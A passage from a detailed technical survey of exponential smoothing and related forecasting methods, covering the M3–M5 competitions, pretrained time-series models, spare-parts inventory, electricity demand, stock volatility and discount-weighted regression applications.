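The most accurate method in M3 was Theta, a new method by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos. Its symmetric error averaged about 16.9 percent for annual series, 9.0 percent for quarterly series and 13.9 percent for monthly series, lower than the damped trend method's in each group.

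The original description seems to have little to do with Brown. After removing any seasonal pattern, the forecaster fits an ordinary straight line, a + bt, to the whole record. A second series doubles each observation's distance from the line:

z(t) = 2x(t) − (a + bt)

The forecaster extends the line, forecasts z by simple smoothing and averages the two results. In 2003, Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that the result is simple smoothing with a drift. The proof needs only the lag of simple smoothing behind a line, which is b(1 − α)/α for a long record. Smoothing z gives twice the smoothed level of x, minus the smoothed line:

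2S(t) − [a + bt − b(1 − α)/α]

Averaging this with the extended line, a + b(t + m), cancels a + bt and leaves

forecast for m periods ahead = S(t) + (b/2)[m + (1 − α)/α]

The forecast rises by half the slope of the fitted line in each period. The other term corrects half of the lag.

If the smoothed level is 100, the slope is 4 and α = 0.2, the level lags the series by 16, so the series now stands at about 116. Simple smoothing forecasts 100 at every horizon. A line that fully corrects the lag forecasts 120 for the next period and 164 for twelve periods ahead. Theta forecasts 110 and 132, halfway between the two. If the series keeps rising by 4 a period, Theta's forecast for twelve periods ahead is 32 too low, and simple smoothing's is 64 too low. If growth stops at once, Theta's forecast is 16 too high, and the full line's is 48 too high. At this horizon, Theta avoids the largest error in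 both cases.

Theta and the damped trend therefore both project growth cautiously. Theta estimates the slope from the whole record without discounting, so its estimate is steadier than a smoothed trend. This suits the short business series common in M3, but would work much less well for a series whose growth had recently reversed.

### M4 and M5

M4, which opened in January 2018, had 100,000 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos published the results for 61 methods, which they ranked by the average of two error ratios. Each ratio divided a method's error by that of a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. One used symmetric percentage errors, and the other used absolute errors scaled by the past changes in each series. A method with an average below 1 beat the no-change forecast.

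| Method | Symmetric error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No change, seasonally adjusted | 13.6% | 1.000 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.1% | 0.975 |
| Holt | 13.8% | 0.971 |
| Damped trend | 12.7% | 0.907 |
| Average of the three smoothing methods | 12.6% | 0.898 |
| Theta | 12.3% | 0.897 |
| Winning hybrid | 11.4% | 0.821 |

The older methods rank in the same order as in the earlier competitions. Damping improves on Holt's method, Theta is slightly more accurate still, and a simple average of three forms of smoothing is about as accurate as Theta.

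Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each series has its own level, seasonal factors and smoothing constants, and formulas like Winters's update the level and seasonal factors. The program divides the data by the level and seasonal factors, which puts products selling 50 and 50,000 units on the same scale. The network learns from many series at once how the adjusted data usually continue. Multiplying its output by the latest level and the right seasonal factor gives the forecast. Smyl fitted the smoothing constants and the network together.

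In effect the network replaced Holt's straight-line trend, while smoothing handled the level and seasonality. The hybrid's symmetric error was 9 percent lower than that of the three-method average and 8 percent lower than Theta's. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the three-method average, and only one beat the no-change forecast. Most of the series were short and unrelated, so a network without smoothing had too little data to learn the level and seasonality.

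The hybrid's extra accuracy took a lot of computing. The organisers timed Theta at about 13 minutes for all 100,000 series and the hybrid at more than five days. The difference hardly matters for a firm that forecasts once a year, but it could rule out the hybrid for one that updates its forecasts every night.

M5, held in 2020, used the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten American stores. Entrants forecast 42,840 series 28 days ahead, covering each product in each store and totals by department, store, state and other groupings. They could also use data on prices, holidays and the days on which some states paid food benefits. The strongest benchmark used only the sales data, with a separately chosen exponential smoothing model for each product in each store, and added up these forecasts to get the totals.

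Of the 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5 percent) beat that benchmark. The contest was open to anyone on the website Kaggle, so many of the other teams were probably beginners or gave up early. The winner's error was 22 percent below the benchmark's, a much wider margin than in M4. The winner used LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, and trained it on large groups of products together.

The margin depended heavily on the level of detail. The organisers scored squared errors relative to the usual day-to-day changes in past sales.

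| Forecast | Smoothing benchmark | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales of all stores | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| One product in one store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all twelve levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

A single product's daily sales are mostly noise, which no method can forecast. Much of the noise cancels in the total, leaving patterns that include the effects of holidays and paydays shared by all products. Smoothing each product separately cannot detect those effects. A stock controller ordering individual products for one store would have gained little from the winning method, but a planner of warehouse staff could have gained a great deal. The result is also stronger evidence about the value of outside information than about autocorrelation, because the benchmark used only past sales.

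### Pretrained forecasting models

Smyl's network was trained on the series it had to forecast. A pretrained forecasting model is trained beforehand on a huge collection of series from many fields, and it then forecasts a new series from its past values without being fitted to it. Technology companies began to release such models in large numbers in 2024, and benchmarks that anyone can run at any time followed.

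Researchers at Salesforce published GIFT-Eval that year. Its 23 datasets contain about 144,000 series, ranging from yearly records to readings taken every few seconds. It divides each method's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. At the end of 2025, the best pretrained models, including Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5, averaged about 0.70. Automatically selected exponential smoothing scored about 1.2, which is worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

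Amazon researchers published fev-bench in 2025, with 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of which include outside variables. It scores both point and probabilistic forecasts. In the results released with Chronos-2, that model's probabilistic error was a little over half that of the seasonal naive forecast, while exponential smoothing again did worse than the seasonal naive forecast. Amazon built both the benchmark and the model, as Salesforce did with GIFT-Eval and Moirai, but outsiders can rerun the tests.

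Smoothing lost by much more in these comparisons than in M4, partly because of the data. An hourly series of electricity use or web traffic has both a daily and a weekly cycle. The standard smoothing models allow only one cycle, so a model with a daily cycle predicts the same hourly pattern for Sunday as for Monday. A seasonal naive forecast that repeats the previous day makes the same mistake, but it does not also project a false trend. Smoothing's good record comes from yearly and monthly business series, which are a small part of the newer benchmarks.

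The seasonal naive forecast is also a weak baseline. If a series is independent noise around a fixed mean, the naive forecast's error contains the noise from two observations, so it is typically √2 times as large as the error from forecasting the mean. The average of all past data would therefore score 0.71 on such a series, close to the best models' average on GIFT-Eval, even though it predicts none of the variation. A version of McLaughlin's warning about the 1982 results applies here. The damped trend, Theta or a simple average of smoothing methods would be a more useful baseline, with a second seasonal cycle where the data have one.

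Researchers can no longer assume that test observations are hidden from the models either. Public benchmarks use public data, and a model trained on most of the world's public series may have been trained on the test data too. Amazon's first Chronos model, for example, was trained on M4's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly series, and its developers reported its results on those series separately. GIFT-Eval provides a training collection that excludes its test data, and its public ranking marks models whose training data overlaps with the test data. But excluding identical series doesn't exclude related ones. A model trained on one region's electricity use during a cold week in 2019 has an unfair advantage in forecasting the next region's use for the same week. Exponential smoothing isn't pretrained on other series, so leakage can only favour the models it is compared with.

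The safest way to keep the answers out of a model's training data is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. The M6 competition did this in 2022 and 2023, when entrants forecast the returns of 100 shares and funds month by month. Live tests are slow, however, and a single year may be unusual.

Computing requirements have also changed since M4. Pretraining takes many processors and billions of observations, but the developer does it only once. Users then don't have to fit a model to each series, and a small pretrained model can be faster than an automatic search through dozens of smoothing or ARIMA models. It still needs far more arithmetic per forecast than Brown's update, which takes one multiplication and two additions.

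## Exponential smoothing in use: stocks, electricity, telephones and markets

Forecasting competitions rank methods by the size of their errors, but the most accurate method doesn't always lead to the best business decisions, such as how many spare parts to buy. Acar and Gardner (2012) compared smoothing methods in a model of the supply chain of a company that makes lubricants and fuel additives. Simple smoothing was the most accurate on average, but the damped trend gave the best customer service at any level of cost, followed by simple smoothing and then Holt's method.

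The two rankings can differ because an average of errors gives a cheap product as much weight as an expensive one. The average also ignores whether errors cancel from month to month or recur in the same direction, and recurring errors do far more damage when a stock takes a year to replenish. Few studies measure costs and service directly, because this requires building a model of the firm's operations first.

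### The Navy's stock

The best documented of these studies is Gardner's *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System* (1990). It examines a US Navy system that forecast demand by simple smoothing. The Navy bought about 50,000 items centrally and distributed them through eleven supply centres. Managers judged their service by the average number of days customers waited for out-of-stock items, and they believed that only a larger stock could shorten the wait.

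Gardner replayed nine years of actual daily demand in a computer simulation. He used 5,661 of the 50,000 items, and these 5,661 accounted for more than 80 percent of customers' orders. Every quarter the program updated the forecasts and used them to recalculate when to reorder and how much. New supplies normally took one to two years to arrive.

With $420 million of stock, the average delay was 41 days when the forecast repeated the latest quarter's demand, 32 days with simple smoothing and 26 days with the damped trend, 19 percent less than with simple smoothing. Alternatively, the damped trend would let the Navy keep the delay at 32 days with about $390 million of stock, a saving of $30 million or 7 percent. Managers chose the saving. The study had cost no more than $150,000.

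The $30 million is a projection. Stocks would shrink only as customers used them up, and Gardner warned that they might rise at first, because the old forecasts had been too low for items with growing demand. He also chose the smoothing constants from the same nine years of data he used to compare the methods. As a partial check, he fitted them to 1,000 items before applying them to the other 4,661, and a later search over all the items gave the same constants.

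Only 12 percent of these series had a significant autocorrelation at a lag of one quarter, but this was weak evidence that a plain average would do. The series had 24 observations on average, and with so few, an autocorrelation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. Zeros and outliers also distorted the autocorrelations. About half of the series had at least a year without any demand, and 92 of the 100 that Gardner checked for outliers had at least one. Graphs showed many erratic trends and sudden jumps that did not show up in the autocorrelations.

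Trends were common among the expensive items. Simple smoothing ignores trends, so if demand is growing, the shortfall accumulates for the year or two until delivery. Gardner thought it mattered even more that the damped trend catches up faster when demand jumps to a new level. Brown's double smoothing did worse than simple smoothing on these items because its forecasts overshot after each jump. Gardner expected Holt's method, with its separate constant for the trend, to do much better.

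He also tried D. W. Trigg and A. G. Leach's 1967 adaptive method, which raises α when recent errors mostly have the same sign. It gave almost the same results as a fixed α, although it should suit demand that jumps.

### A factory and a distributor

Brown's trend methods also did worse than simple smoothing at a factory that made industrial fasteners and had annual sales of £4 million. Gardner describes how Adshead and Price simulated the plant in 1987, with six manufacturing operations on 33 machines, and added up the costs of holding stock, running out and working overtime. They compared simple smoothing with Brown's double and quadratic versions. The cost of running out was hard to measure, so they tried several assumptions about it. Simple smoothing clearly did best under all of them, and the company adopted it. Adshead and Price did not test a damped trend, which did better than simple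 smoothing for the Navy.

In 1993 Flores and colleagues studied 967 products of an electronics distributor, counting the cost of excess stock and the profit lost on missed sales. Simple smoothing with a fixed α was cheapest for products with a profit margin above 10 percent. For the rest, they were surprised to find that the median of past demand was cheaper. A likely explanation is that demand for components is skewed, with many small orders and a few large ones, so the median is lower than the mean. Forecasting too low costs little when the profit on a lost sale is small, so the median may have been cheaper because it tended to forecast low rather than because its errors were small.

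### Parts that rarely sell

Simple smoothing leads to too much stock when demand is intermittent, with many periods of zero. Suppose a workshop needs 10 units of a part in one month out of five, at random. Average demand is 2 units a month, and with α = 0.2 the forecasts also average 2 over all months. But a stock controller usually reorders just after the part has been used, when the forecast averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is 80 percent too high. The forecast then falls by a fifth each month until the part is next needed.

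J. D. Croston proposed a solution in 1972, which was to smooth the size of the orders and the interval between them separately. When an order for D units arrives, Q periods after the previous one, the estimates of size Z and interval P become

Z(new) = αD + (1 − α)Z(old)

P(new) = αQ + (1 − α)P(old)

forecast per period = Z/P

In a month without demand, nothing changes. If there is demand in every period, P stays at 1 and the method is simple smoothing.

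For example, a part might have an estimated order size of 10 units and an estimated interval of 5 months between orders, which gives a forecast of 2 units a month. If the next order is for 15 units and comes after 3 months, then with α = 0.2 the estimated size rises to 11 and the estimated interval falls to 4.6, so the forecast becomes 2.39. With simple smoothing, the forecast would have fallen from 2 to 1.28 over the two months without orders and then risen to 4.02.

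Croston's forecasts are still slightly too high on average because they divide by an uncertain interval. If P is equally likely to be 4 or 6, its average is 5, but the average of 1/P is 0.208, which is more than 1/5. Aris Syntetos and John Boylan corrected for this by multiplying the forecast by 1 − α/2, which lowers it to 2.15 in the example. The correction is approximate and works best when intervals are long. If the part sells every month, Croston's forecast is already unbiased, so with α = 0.2 the correction makes it 10 percent too low.

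Eaves and Kingsman tested the corrected method on 11,203 spare parts held by Britain's Royal Air Force. According to Gardner, it was generally more accurate than Croston's original, and both were significantly more accurate than simple smoothing, although the results varied with the pattern of demand and with whether the data were weekly, monthly or quarterly. Eaves and Kingsman then calculated the stock each method required and extrapolated from the sample to the whole inventory. Simple smoothing required 13.6 percent more stock than the corrected method, an extra £285 million.

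These two figures imply a total of about £2.1 billion under the corrected method. The saving is large partly because the air force had so much stock, and a firm with fast-moving products shouldn't expect anything like 13.6 percent. Like the Navy's $30 million, the saving is an estimate of what a better method would have achieved.

Commercial experience supports the same conclusion, but in less detail. REF's *Intermittent demand categorization and forecasting*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes a project from 2001 to 2003 between the software company Syncron and Bucks New University. It reports "marked reductions in inventories" from the corrected method. Universities submit such case studies to show the value of their own research, so this one is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

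Researchers disagree about when to switch from simple smoothing. Johnston and Boylan found in simulations that Croston's method is better once the average interval between orders exceeds 1.25 review periods, and that variation in the size of orders hardly matters. Syntetos and colleagues put the threshold for the corrected method at 1.32 periods and also required the standard deviation of order sizes to exceed 0.7 of their mean. They tested their rules on 3,000 real series. Gardner points out that another paper by two of the same researchers used the same data with different measures of error and did not find Croston's original method consistently better than simple smoothing.

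Croston's method has another weakness that matters for ageing equipment. It updates its estimates only when an order arrives, so a part that nobody will need again keeps the same forecast forever. With simple smoothing, the forecast would decay towards zero. In 2011 Teunter, Syntetos and Babai addressed this by smoothing the probability of demand in every period, including periods without orders.

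Setting a safety stock also requires an estimate of how much demand varies around the forecast. Brown measured this variability by the mean absolute deviation, the average size of the forecast errors ignoring sign, because it is as easy to smooth as demand itself. Zehna objected that statisticians had long known the measure's weaknesses and that Brown's book mentioned none of them. Forecasters usually estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the mean absolute deviation by 1.25, a factor that is right for normally distributed errors. For a part that sells 10 units in one month out of ten and none in the others, the true standard deviation is 3, but this calculation gives 2.25.

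Stock records can mislead in another way, since they often show what a firm sold instead of what customers wanted. If 20 customers ask for a part and only 12 are in stock, the record shows 12, and smoothing that figure lowers the forecast just when it should rise. Bell replaced such observations with the expected demand, given that demand was at least as large as the available stock. In simulations this worked well as long as the firm ran out in no more than half of the periods.

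### Electricity every half-hour

Electricity demand is strongly autocorrelated at several lags. Demand at 8 a.m. on Tuesday resembles demand half an hour earlier, at 8 a.m. on Monday, and at 8 a.m. on the previous Tuesday. Winters's method allows only one seasonal cycle, so a forecaster must choose between the day, with 48 half-hours, and the week, with 336. Unlike a daily cycle, a weekly cycle can handle weekends, but each seasonal factor is updated only once a week, so the forecaster can't use Monday's morning peak to update the factors for Tuesday's.

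James Taylor of the University of Oxford gave Winters's method a second cycle in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting Using Double Seasonal Exponential Smoothing* (2003). With I₁ for the daily factors, I₂ for the weekly ones, and A, B₁, B₂ and C for the smoothing constants, the equations are

S(t) = A × x(t)/[I₁(t−48) × I₂(t−336)] + (1 − A)[S(t−1) + T(t−1)]

T(t) = C[S(t) − S(t−1)] + (1 − C)T(t−1)

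I₁(t) = B₁ × x(t)/[S(t) × I₂(t−336)] + (1 − B₁)I₁(t−48)

I₂(t) = B₂ × x(t)/[S(t) × I₁(t−48)] + (1 − B₂)I₂(t−336)

forecast for m periods ahead = [S(t) + mT(t)] × I₁(t−48+m) × I₂(t−336+m)

The last line applies to forecasts up to a day ahead. Suppose the level is 30,000 megawatts with no trend, and the daily factor for 8 a.m. is 1.10. If the weekly factor for that time is 1.02 on Monday and 0.80 on Sunday, the forecast is 33,660 megawatts for Monday and 26,400 for Sunday. An unusually high peak on Monday morning raises the daily factor, which raises the forecast for Tuesday morning.

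The errors of this method were still autocorrelated, so if demand was above the forecast, it would probably still be above it half an hour later. A warm afternoon might raise demand for a few hours, which is longer than noise would last but doesn't amount to a new level. Taylor therefore modelled each error as a fraction λ of the previous one plus new noise, and added λ^m times the latest error to the forecast for m periods ahead. With λ = 0.8, an error of 1,000 megawatts adds 800 to the next forecast, 410 to the forecast for two hours ahead and practically nothing to the forecast for the same time tomorrow.

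This correction is a first-order autoregression, which returns to its mean. The level and seasonal factors follow lasting changes, and the correction accounts for temporary ones.

Taylor tested the method on demand in England and Wales, forecasting from half an hour to a day ahead. The corrected double seasonal method was more accurate than the usual Holt-Winters methods and a carefully chosen ARIMA model with both cycles. The data covered twelve weeks from June to August 2000, according to *Short-term electricity demand forecasting in the time domain* (van de Ruitenbeek, 2017). Taylor used eight weeks to fit the models and four to test them. The test period contained 1,344 half-hours but only four Sundays, and no Christmas or cold spell.

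Later work supports the method. Van de Ruitenbeek cites a 2006 study by Taylor and colleagues, which added hourly data from Rio de Janeiro and compared six methods that use only past demand. Smoothing was more accurate than more complex alternatives such as a neural network. But Van de Ruitenbeek's own models, which described the two cycles with sine and cosine waves, did almost as well as Taylor's on the British data. None of these methods uses weather data, which matters less for forecasting the next half-hour than the next day.

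### The volatility of share prices

Nobody can forecast next week's return on a share index with much success, but its likely size is easier to predict. Turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks, so squared returns are autocorrelated even when returns are not. Suppose a market has calm weeks, when returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, and turbulent weeks, when it is 3 percent. Both types are equally common, and each week has a 90 percent chance of being the same type as the last. If returns are normal with a mean of zero and their signs are random, they have no autocorrelation, but their squares have an autocorrelation of 0.13 at one week and 0.10 at two, shrinking by a fifth with each further week.

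Low autocorrelation that dies away slowly is what a drifting level looks like under heavy noise, and a small α suits it. Traders therefore smooth squared returns to estimate the variance:

variance forecast(t) = α × [return(t−1)]² + (1 − α) × variance forecast(t−1)

The return here is measured from its mean. The main alternatives are GARCH models, which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986. The simplest has the same form as exponential smoothing, but with two free coefficients and an added constant, so its forecasts usually drift back towards a long-run average variance. Other versions allow for share prices becoming more volatile after a fall than after a rise of the same size.

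Taylor (2004), in *Volatility Forecasting with Smooth Transition Exponential Smoothing*, let α depend on the sign and size of the latest return, r:

α = 1/[1 + exp(a + br + c|r|)]

This keeps α between 0 and 1. Fitted to 200 weeks of the S&P 500, the formula gives an α of 0.112 after a week with no change, 0.088 after a fall of 4 percent and 0.051 after a rise of 4 percent. The best fixed α was 0.107. Large returns therefore get less weight than small ones. Trigg and Leach intended the opposite for sales, where a run of large errors suggests that the level has moved. If the previous forecast of the standard deviation was 2 percent, a 4 percent fall raises it to 2.25 percent and a 4 percent rise raises it to 2.15 percent. The fixed α would raise it to 2.30 percent in both cases.

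Taylor compared 15 methods of forecasting volatility on eight stock indices, including those of Amsterdam and Tokyo. He made 200 one-week-ahead forecasts for each index, refitting every method each week to the previous 200 weeks. Nobody can observe volatility directly, so he estimated it from the five daily returns within each week. The first column of figures below is the root mean squared error relative to the adaptive method, averaged over the indices. The second is the average rank by how much of the variation in volatility the forecasts explained, where 1 is the best.

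| Method | Relative error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, sign and size | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Autoregression on past weekly volatility | 1.00 | 7.3 |
| GARCH with extra response to falls, daily data | 1.03 | 5.3 |
| GARCH, daily data | 1.06 | 7.1 |
| Smoothing with fixed α | 1.10 | 7.6 |
| GARCH, weekly data | 1.14 | 9.0 |

The margin over GARCH depends on the data each method used. Taylor fitted the adaptive method to volatility calculated from daily returns, which the weekly GARCH models did not use. Its advantage over the best GARCH model with daily data was only about 3 percent. The fixed-α method in the table used the same data as the adaptive one and still did 10 percent worse, so letting α vary did help.

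The adaptive method had the lowest error outright only for Hong Kong and Singapore. In New York it tied for first with an ordinary autoregression on the logarithm of past volatility, which also matched it on average error. All the methods left most of the variation unexplained. The adaptive forecasts explained 6 percent in New York and 33 percent in Tokyo, where they did best. When Taylor instead measured volatility by squared weekly returns, the methods' average errors hardly differed, because a single squared return is a very noisy measure.

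Taylor's 2004 results applied only to weekly forecasts. Liu, Taylor and Choo (2020) examined daily forecasts in *Further empirical evidence on the forecasting of volatility*. Gardner considered Taylor's method the only adaptive version of simple smoothing to have shown a significant gain in accuracy over a fixed α.

### Where smoothing lost

Smoothing reacts to a change only after it appears in the data, so it does badly when the causes of demand are known in advance. Fildes, Randall and Stubbs (1997), in *One day ahead demand forecasting in the utility industries*, studied daily water demand in London and gas demand in north-west England. For water, smoothing with an effect for each day of the week fitted slightly better than a Box–Jenkins model. But in both industries, models that included weather produced more accurate forecasts than methods based on past demand alone.

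The water data show why. In February 1991 demand jumped because a thaw caused large leaks in the pipes. The weather model added up the degrees of frost on previous days, so it could anticipate such increases. Smoothing could respond only after demand had risen. In summer, overnight rain reduced the next day's demand because people left their hosepipes off.

The effect of overnight rain changed as the gardening season went on, so Fildes and colleagues re-estimated the weather model's coefficients on a moving window of recent days, a cruder form of discounting. Old weather forecasts were too expensive to buy, so for water they used the weather that actually occurred. Their figures therefore overstate the model's accuracy in practice, where errors in the weather forecast would add to the model's own. For gas, they measured accuracy with both actual and forecast weather, and they concluded that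 the benefit of including weather depended on the industry and on the quality of the weather forecast.

Exponential smoothing lost two more comparisons on telephone data, for different reasons. In 1998 Fildes and colleagues compared methods on 261 telecommunications series that contained little noise and fell very steadily. The best method estimated the slope from the median of past changes and projected it without damping. Damping underestimates such steady declines. If a series drops by 2 units every month, a damped trend with φ = 0.9 forecasts a total drop of 12.9 units over the next year, when the actual drop is 24. The study also found that refitting the smoothing constants before each forecast worked better than fitting them once.

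The other case in which smoothing did worse was forecasting calls to telemarketing centres, which Bianchi and colleagues studied in the same year. Special events had shifted the number of calls, and ARIMA models with added intervention terms for these events were more accurate than the additive and multiplicative Holt-Winters methods. This is weak evidence that ARIMA itself is more accurate than smoothing, because only the ARIMA models had the extra terms. A forecaster can add similar terms to a smoothing model.

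Turning points are harder to prepare for. In 1986 Holmes studied economic series with dramatic reversals and found that Holt's method did worse than models that included other variables. A trend method keeps projecting the old direction until enough new data have changed its estimate of the trend.

### Seven failures in 66 papers

Gardner listed 66 papers published between 1985 and 2005 that applied exponential smoothing to real data, from ambulance calls to winning margins in Australian football. He left out forecasting competitions and studies that used only simulated data. By his reading, smoothing failed to give reasonable accuracy in only seven of the papers, and he offered an explanation for each.

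Four of the seven are the cases just described. In the fifth, Box–Jenkins models beat Holt-Winters on sales of IBM products. In the sixth, simple smoothing did poorly on supermarket scanner data, where several related series affected one another. In the seventh, Willemain and colleagues claimed that their patented method, which resamples past demand, forecast intermittent demand better than both simple smoothing and Croston's method. Gardner objected that they had understated the uncertainty of both rivals' forecasts by applying Brown's formula for demand over a lead time, and had ignored the corrected versions of Croston's method.

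Seven out of 66 is 11 percent, but this isn't a failure rate in the usual sense because, as Gardner admits, many of the studies were not designed to compare methods. If only half of the papers had tested smoothing against a serious rival, the same seven failures would be 21 percent of those tests. Around three-fifths of the entries in his list name just one form of smoothing, so they can't show whether another form would have done better. "Reasonable" accuracy, which Gardner did not define, is also a lower standard than beating another method.

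His selection probably also favours smoothing a little. He excluded a 2001 paper by Shoesmith and Pinder, who had found another method more accurate on several series of inventory demand, because they did not disclose which smoothing methods they used. That was a fair reason, but it removed an unfavourable result. Gardner was also an author of five of the 66 papers and helped to invent the damped trend. Firms and researchers are also more likely to publish an application that worked.

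Some of his explanations are stronger than others. His objection to Willemain's study identifies a mistake in the comparison. For the IBM sales, he suggests that a damped trend would have done better, but nobody had tried it on those data. In the remaining cases he explains why smoothing lost, but the losses still count, because water and gas companies needed forecasts that accounted for the weather and the telephone series needed an undamped trend.

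These explanations are still useful if a forecaster can apply them beforehand. A forecaster could have seen the steady telephone declines on a graph, and could find many of the events that affect a call centre on a calendar. A water company knows that frost bursts pipes. The turning points are harder to anticipate, because forecasters can seldom tell from past values alone that a series is about to reverse.

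## Discount weighted regression and dynamic linear models in use

Ameen forecast the airline passenger numbers from their own past values, as smoothing does, but many later users of discount weighted regression wanted to forecast one quantity from another. In that case, discounting older data keeps the estimated relationship between the two up to date.

*Regression Analysis*, a chapter of Gardner's forecasting manual, has an example from Brookshire Cookware, a Texas company that predicts warranty claims from the previous quarter's production. Claims rose with production, but more slowly in 1999. An ordinary regression on the eight quarters of data forecasts 50,900 claims for the quarter after the company makes 520,000 units. With the squared errors discounted by 0.7 a quarter, the forecast is 49,100. The example doesn't give the actual number of claims, so it doesn't show which forecast was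 better.

Gardner chose 0.7 because it brought the line closest to the last data point. He also suggests trying several factors and keeping the one with the smallest root mean squared error. On the data used to fit the line, this search always selects 1.0, because that factor gives ordinary least squares, which minimizes the unweighted squared error. In the example, the root mean squared error is 1,800 claims for the ordinary line and 2,200 for the discounted line. The search makes sense only if the errors come from forecasts of later data. The spreadsheet follows Gardner's 1993 case study on forecasting part failures in computer systems.

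The bank in *Sequential estimation of a time dependent advertising effectiveness model* was Britain's National Girobank. Its analysts used Simon Broadbent's model, in which public awareness depends on a decaying total of past advertising. An earlier study had selected a version with fixed coefficients from a wide class of Box–Jenkins models. Discounting let the coefficients fall slowly as a campaign aged, or change suddenly when a competitor acted. The study tracked these changes, but a plausible path for a coefficient does not establish that forecasts of awareness improved.

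### Correcting people's forecasts

Managers often adjust or replace statistical forecasts with their own, and these can be wrong in a consistent direction. The economist Henri Theil proposed a correction. Regress the actual values on the past forecasts,

actual = a + b × forecast

and put each new forecast through the fitted line. The correction fails if the forecaster's habits change. Suppose a manager's forecasts are 10 units too low for 20 months and then, after a warning, right on average. Five months later, a plain average of the past errors still adds 8 units to every forecast. With a discount factor of 0.8, the correction has fallen to 3.3.

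Goodwin (1997), in *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression*, tested Theil's method with and without discounting on forecasts that 100 people made in an experiment. The experiment used stationary and nonstationary series with low or high noise. The discounted version improved accuracy significantly where the signal changed or became easier to see over time. Theil's original worked best on very noisy series, as one would expect, since discounting leaves fewer observations to average out the noise. But the original made forecasts much less accurate on some series, while the discounted version never made them significantly worse.

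Triantafyllopoulos cited this experiment in 2006 to support a much broader claim. He wrote that, according to the "reviews" of Ameen and Goodwin, discount weighted regression can model series efficiently "in a wide range of situations". Ameen's work is a 1988 article on sequential discount estimation by one of the method's inventors, and Goodwin's is the experiment, so neither is a review of applications. Goodwin did find good performance over a wide range of conditions, but he was using the method to correct human forecasts and compared it with Theil's method. He didn't compare it with Holt-Winters or an ARIMA model as a way of forecasting the series themselves. Later in the same paper, Triantafyllopoulos was more careful, saying that the method generally worked well in his experience but might not suit every process.

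### River flow

High water reaches upstream gauges first, so their readings help forecast the flow downstream. Ciupak, Ozga-Zielinski and colleagues (2015) applied discount weighted regression to this problem in *The application of dynamic linear bayesian models in hydrological forecasting*. Ciupak's *Niepewność w prognozowaniu hydrologicznym* ("Uncertainty in Hydrological Forecasting", 2021) gives detailed results for the Upper Narew in Poland.

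The models estimated each day's flow at Wizna from five readings taken two days earlier: the flow at two other gauges, rainfall, and the highest and lowest temperatures. Ciupak calibrated them on 1990 and 1991 and tested them on the next four years. The table below also includes varying-coefficient regression, a similar Bayesian model without a fixed discount factor. Errors are in cubic metres per second.

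| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Discount weighted regression | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Varying-coefficient regression | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Linear regression | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Neural network | 11.4 | 6.4 |

The margin over linear regression is large, but the models used different data. Linear regression and the neural network kept the coefficients fitted to data from 1990 and 1991. The two Bayesian models updated theirs every day using the observed flow at Wizna, which was not an input to the other two. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from using the river's latest flow, and a forecast that repeated that flow would have been a useful baseline. The neural network was also very small, with a single hidden unit.

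Ciupak used one discount factor, 0.96, for all the coefficients, so the method amounted to exponentially weighted regression with a Bayesian starting point. An observation loses half its weight in 17 days. In the calibration years, the results depended heavily on how uncertain the starting coefficients were assumed to be. With a starting variance of 1 for each coefficient, discount weighted regression had an error of 9.1, against 8.3 for varying-coefficient regression. With a starting variance of 5.1, the errors were 5.3 and 6.8, respectively. By the test years, the starting values no longer mattered.

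The errors of all four models were still strongly autocorrelated. For discount weighted regression, the Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.76 implies an autocorrelation of about 0.6 from one day to the next. Taylor's correction for electricity demand, which carries part of the latest error forward, might have helped here too. Ciupak suggests a lower discount factor during floods, when the flow changes quickly.

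Another hydrological study, *Bayesian dynamic modelling for nonstationary hydroclimatic time series forecasting* (2008), found a much smaller gain. Its dynamic regression made only marginally better forecasts than Box–Jenkins models. The paper describes the method's main strength as measuring the uncertainty of the forecasts.

### Letting past errors choose the rate

Gardner and Ciupak chose their discount factors partly by judgment. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, based the choice on past forecast errors. For each candidate rate, their procedure computes the forecast that rate would have given in every past period, using only earlier data. It then keeps the rate with the smallest mean squared error.

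As the record grows, the error of the resulting forecast provably approaches that of the best fixed rate. This holds for a constant mean with autocorrelated noise, a random walk with noise and several kinds of trend, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which of these describes the series. For a first-order autoregression, the theory shows that discounting beats the plain mean once the autocorrelation exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as in simple smoothing.

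A sudden change in the mean is harder, because the procedure reacts slowly. It minimises the average error over the whole record, so a few bad forecasts after the change hardly affect the choice. For a moving average whose length the procedure selects, the wait is roughly

(σ/Δ)√(3T) periods

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Δ is the size of the jump and T is the length of the record. With 200 observations and a jump of one standard deviation, this is about 24 periods, or six years of quarterly data. With 800 observations it is 49 periods, so a longer record makes the procedure slower. Giraitis and colleagues suggest searching over the starting point of the evaluation as well, so that old data can't outvote new data.

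Discounting can reduce forecast error substantially once enough observations have followed a change. In one simulation of 200 periods, the mean rose by one standard deviation 40 periods before the end. Exponential weights with a selected discount rate had a mean squared error 35 percent below that of the whole-record average. Averaging only the observations after the jump, which requires knowing when it happened, gave an error 39 percent below that of the whole-record average.

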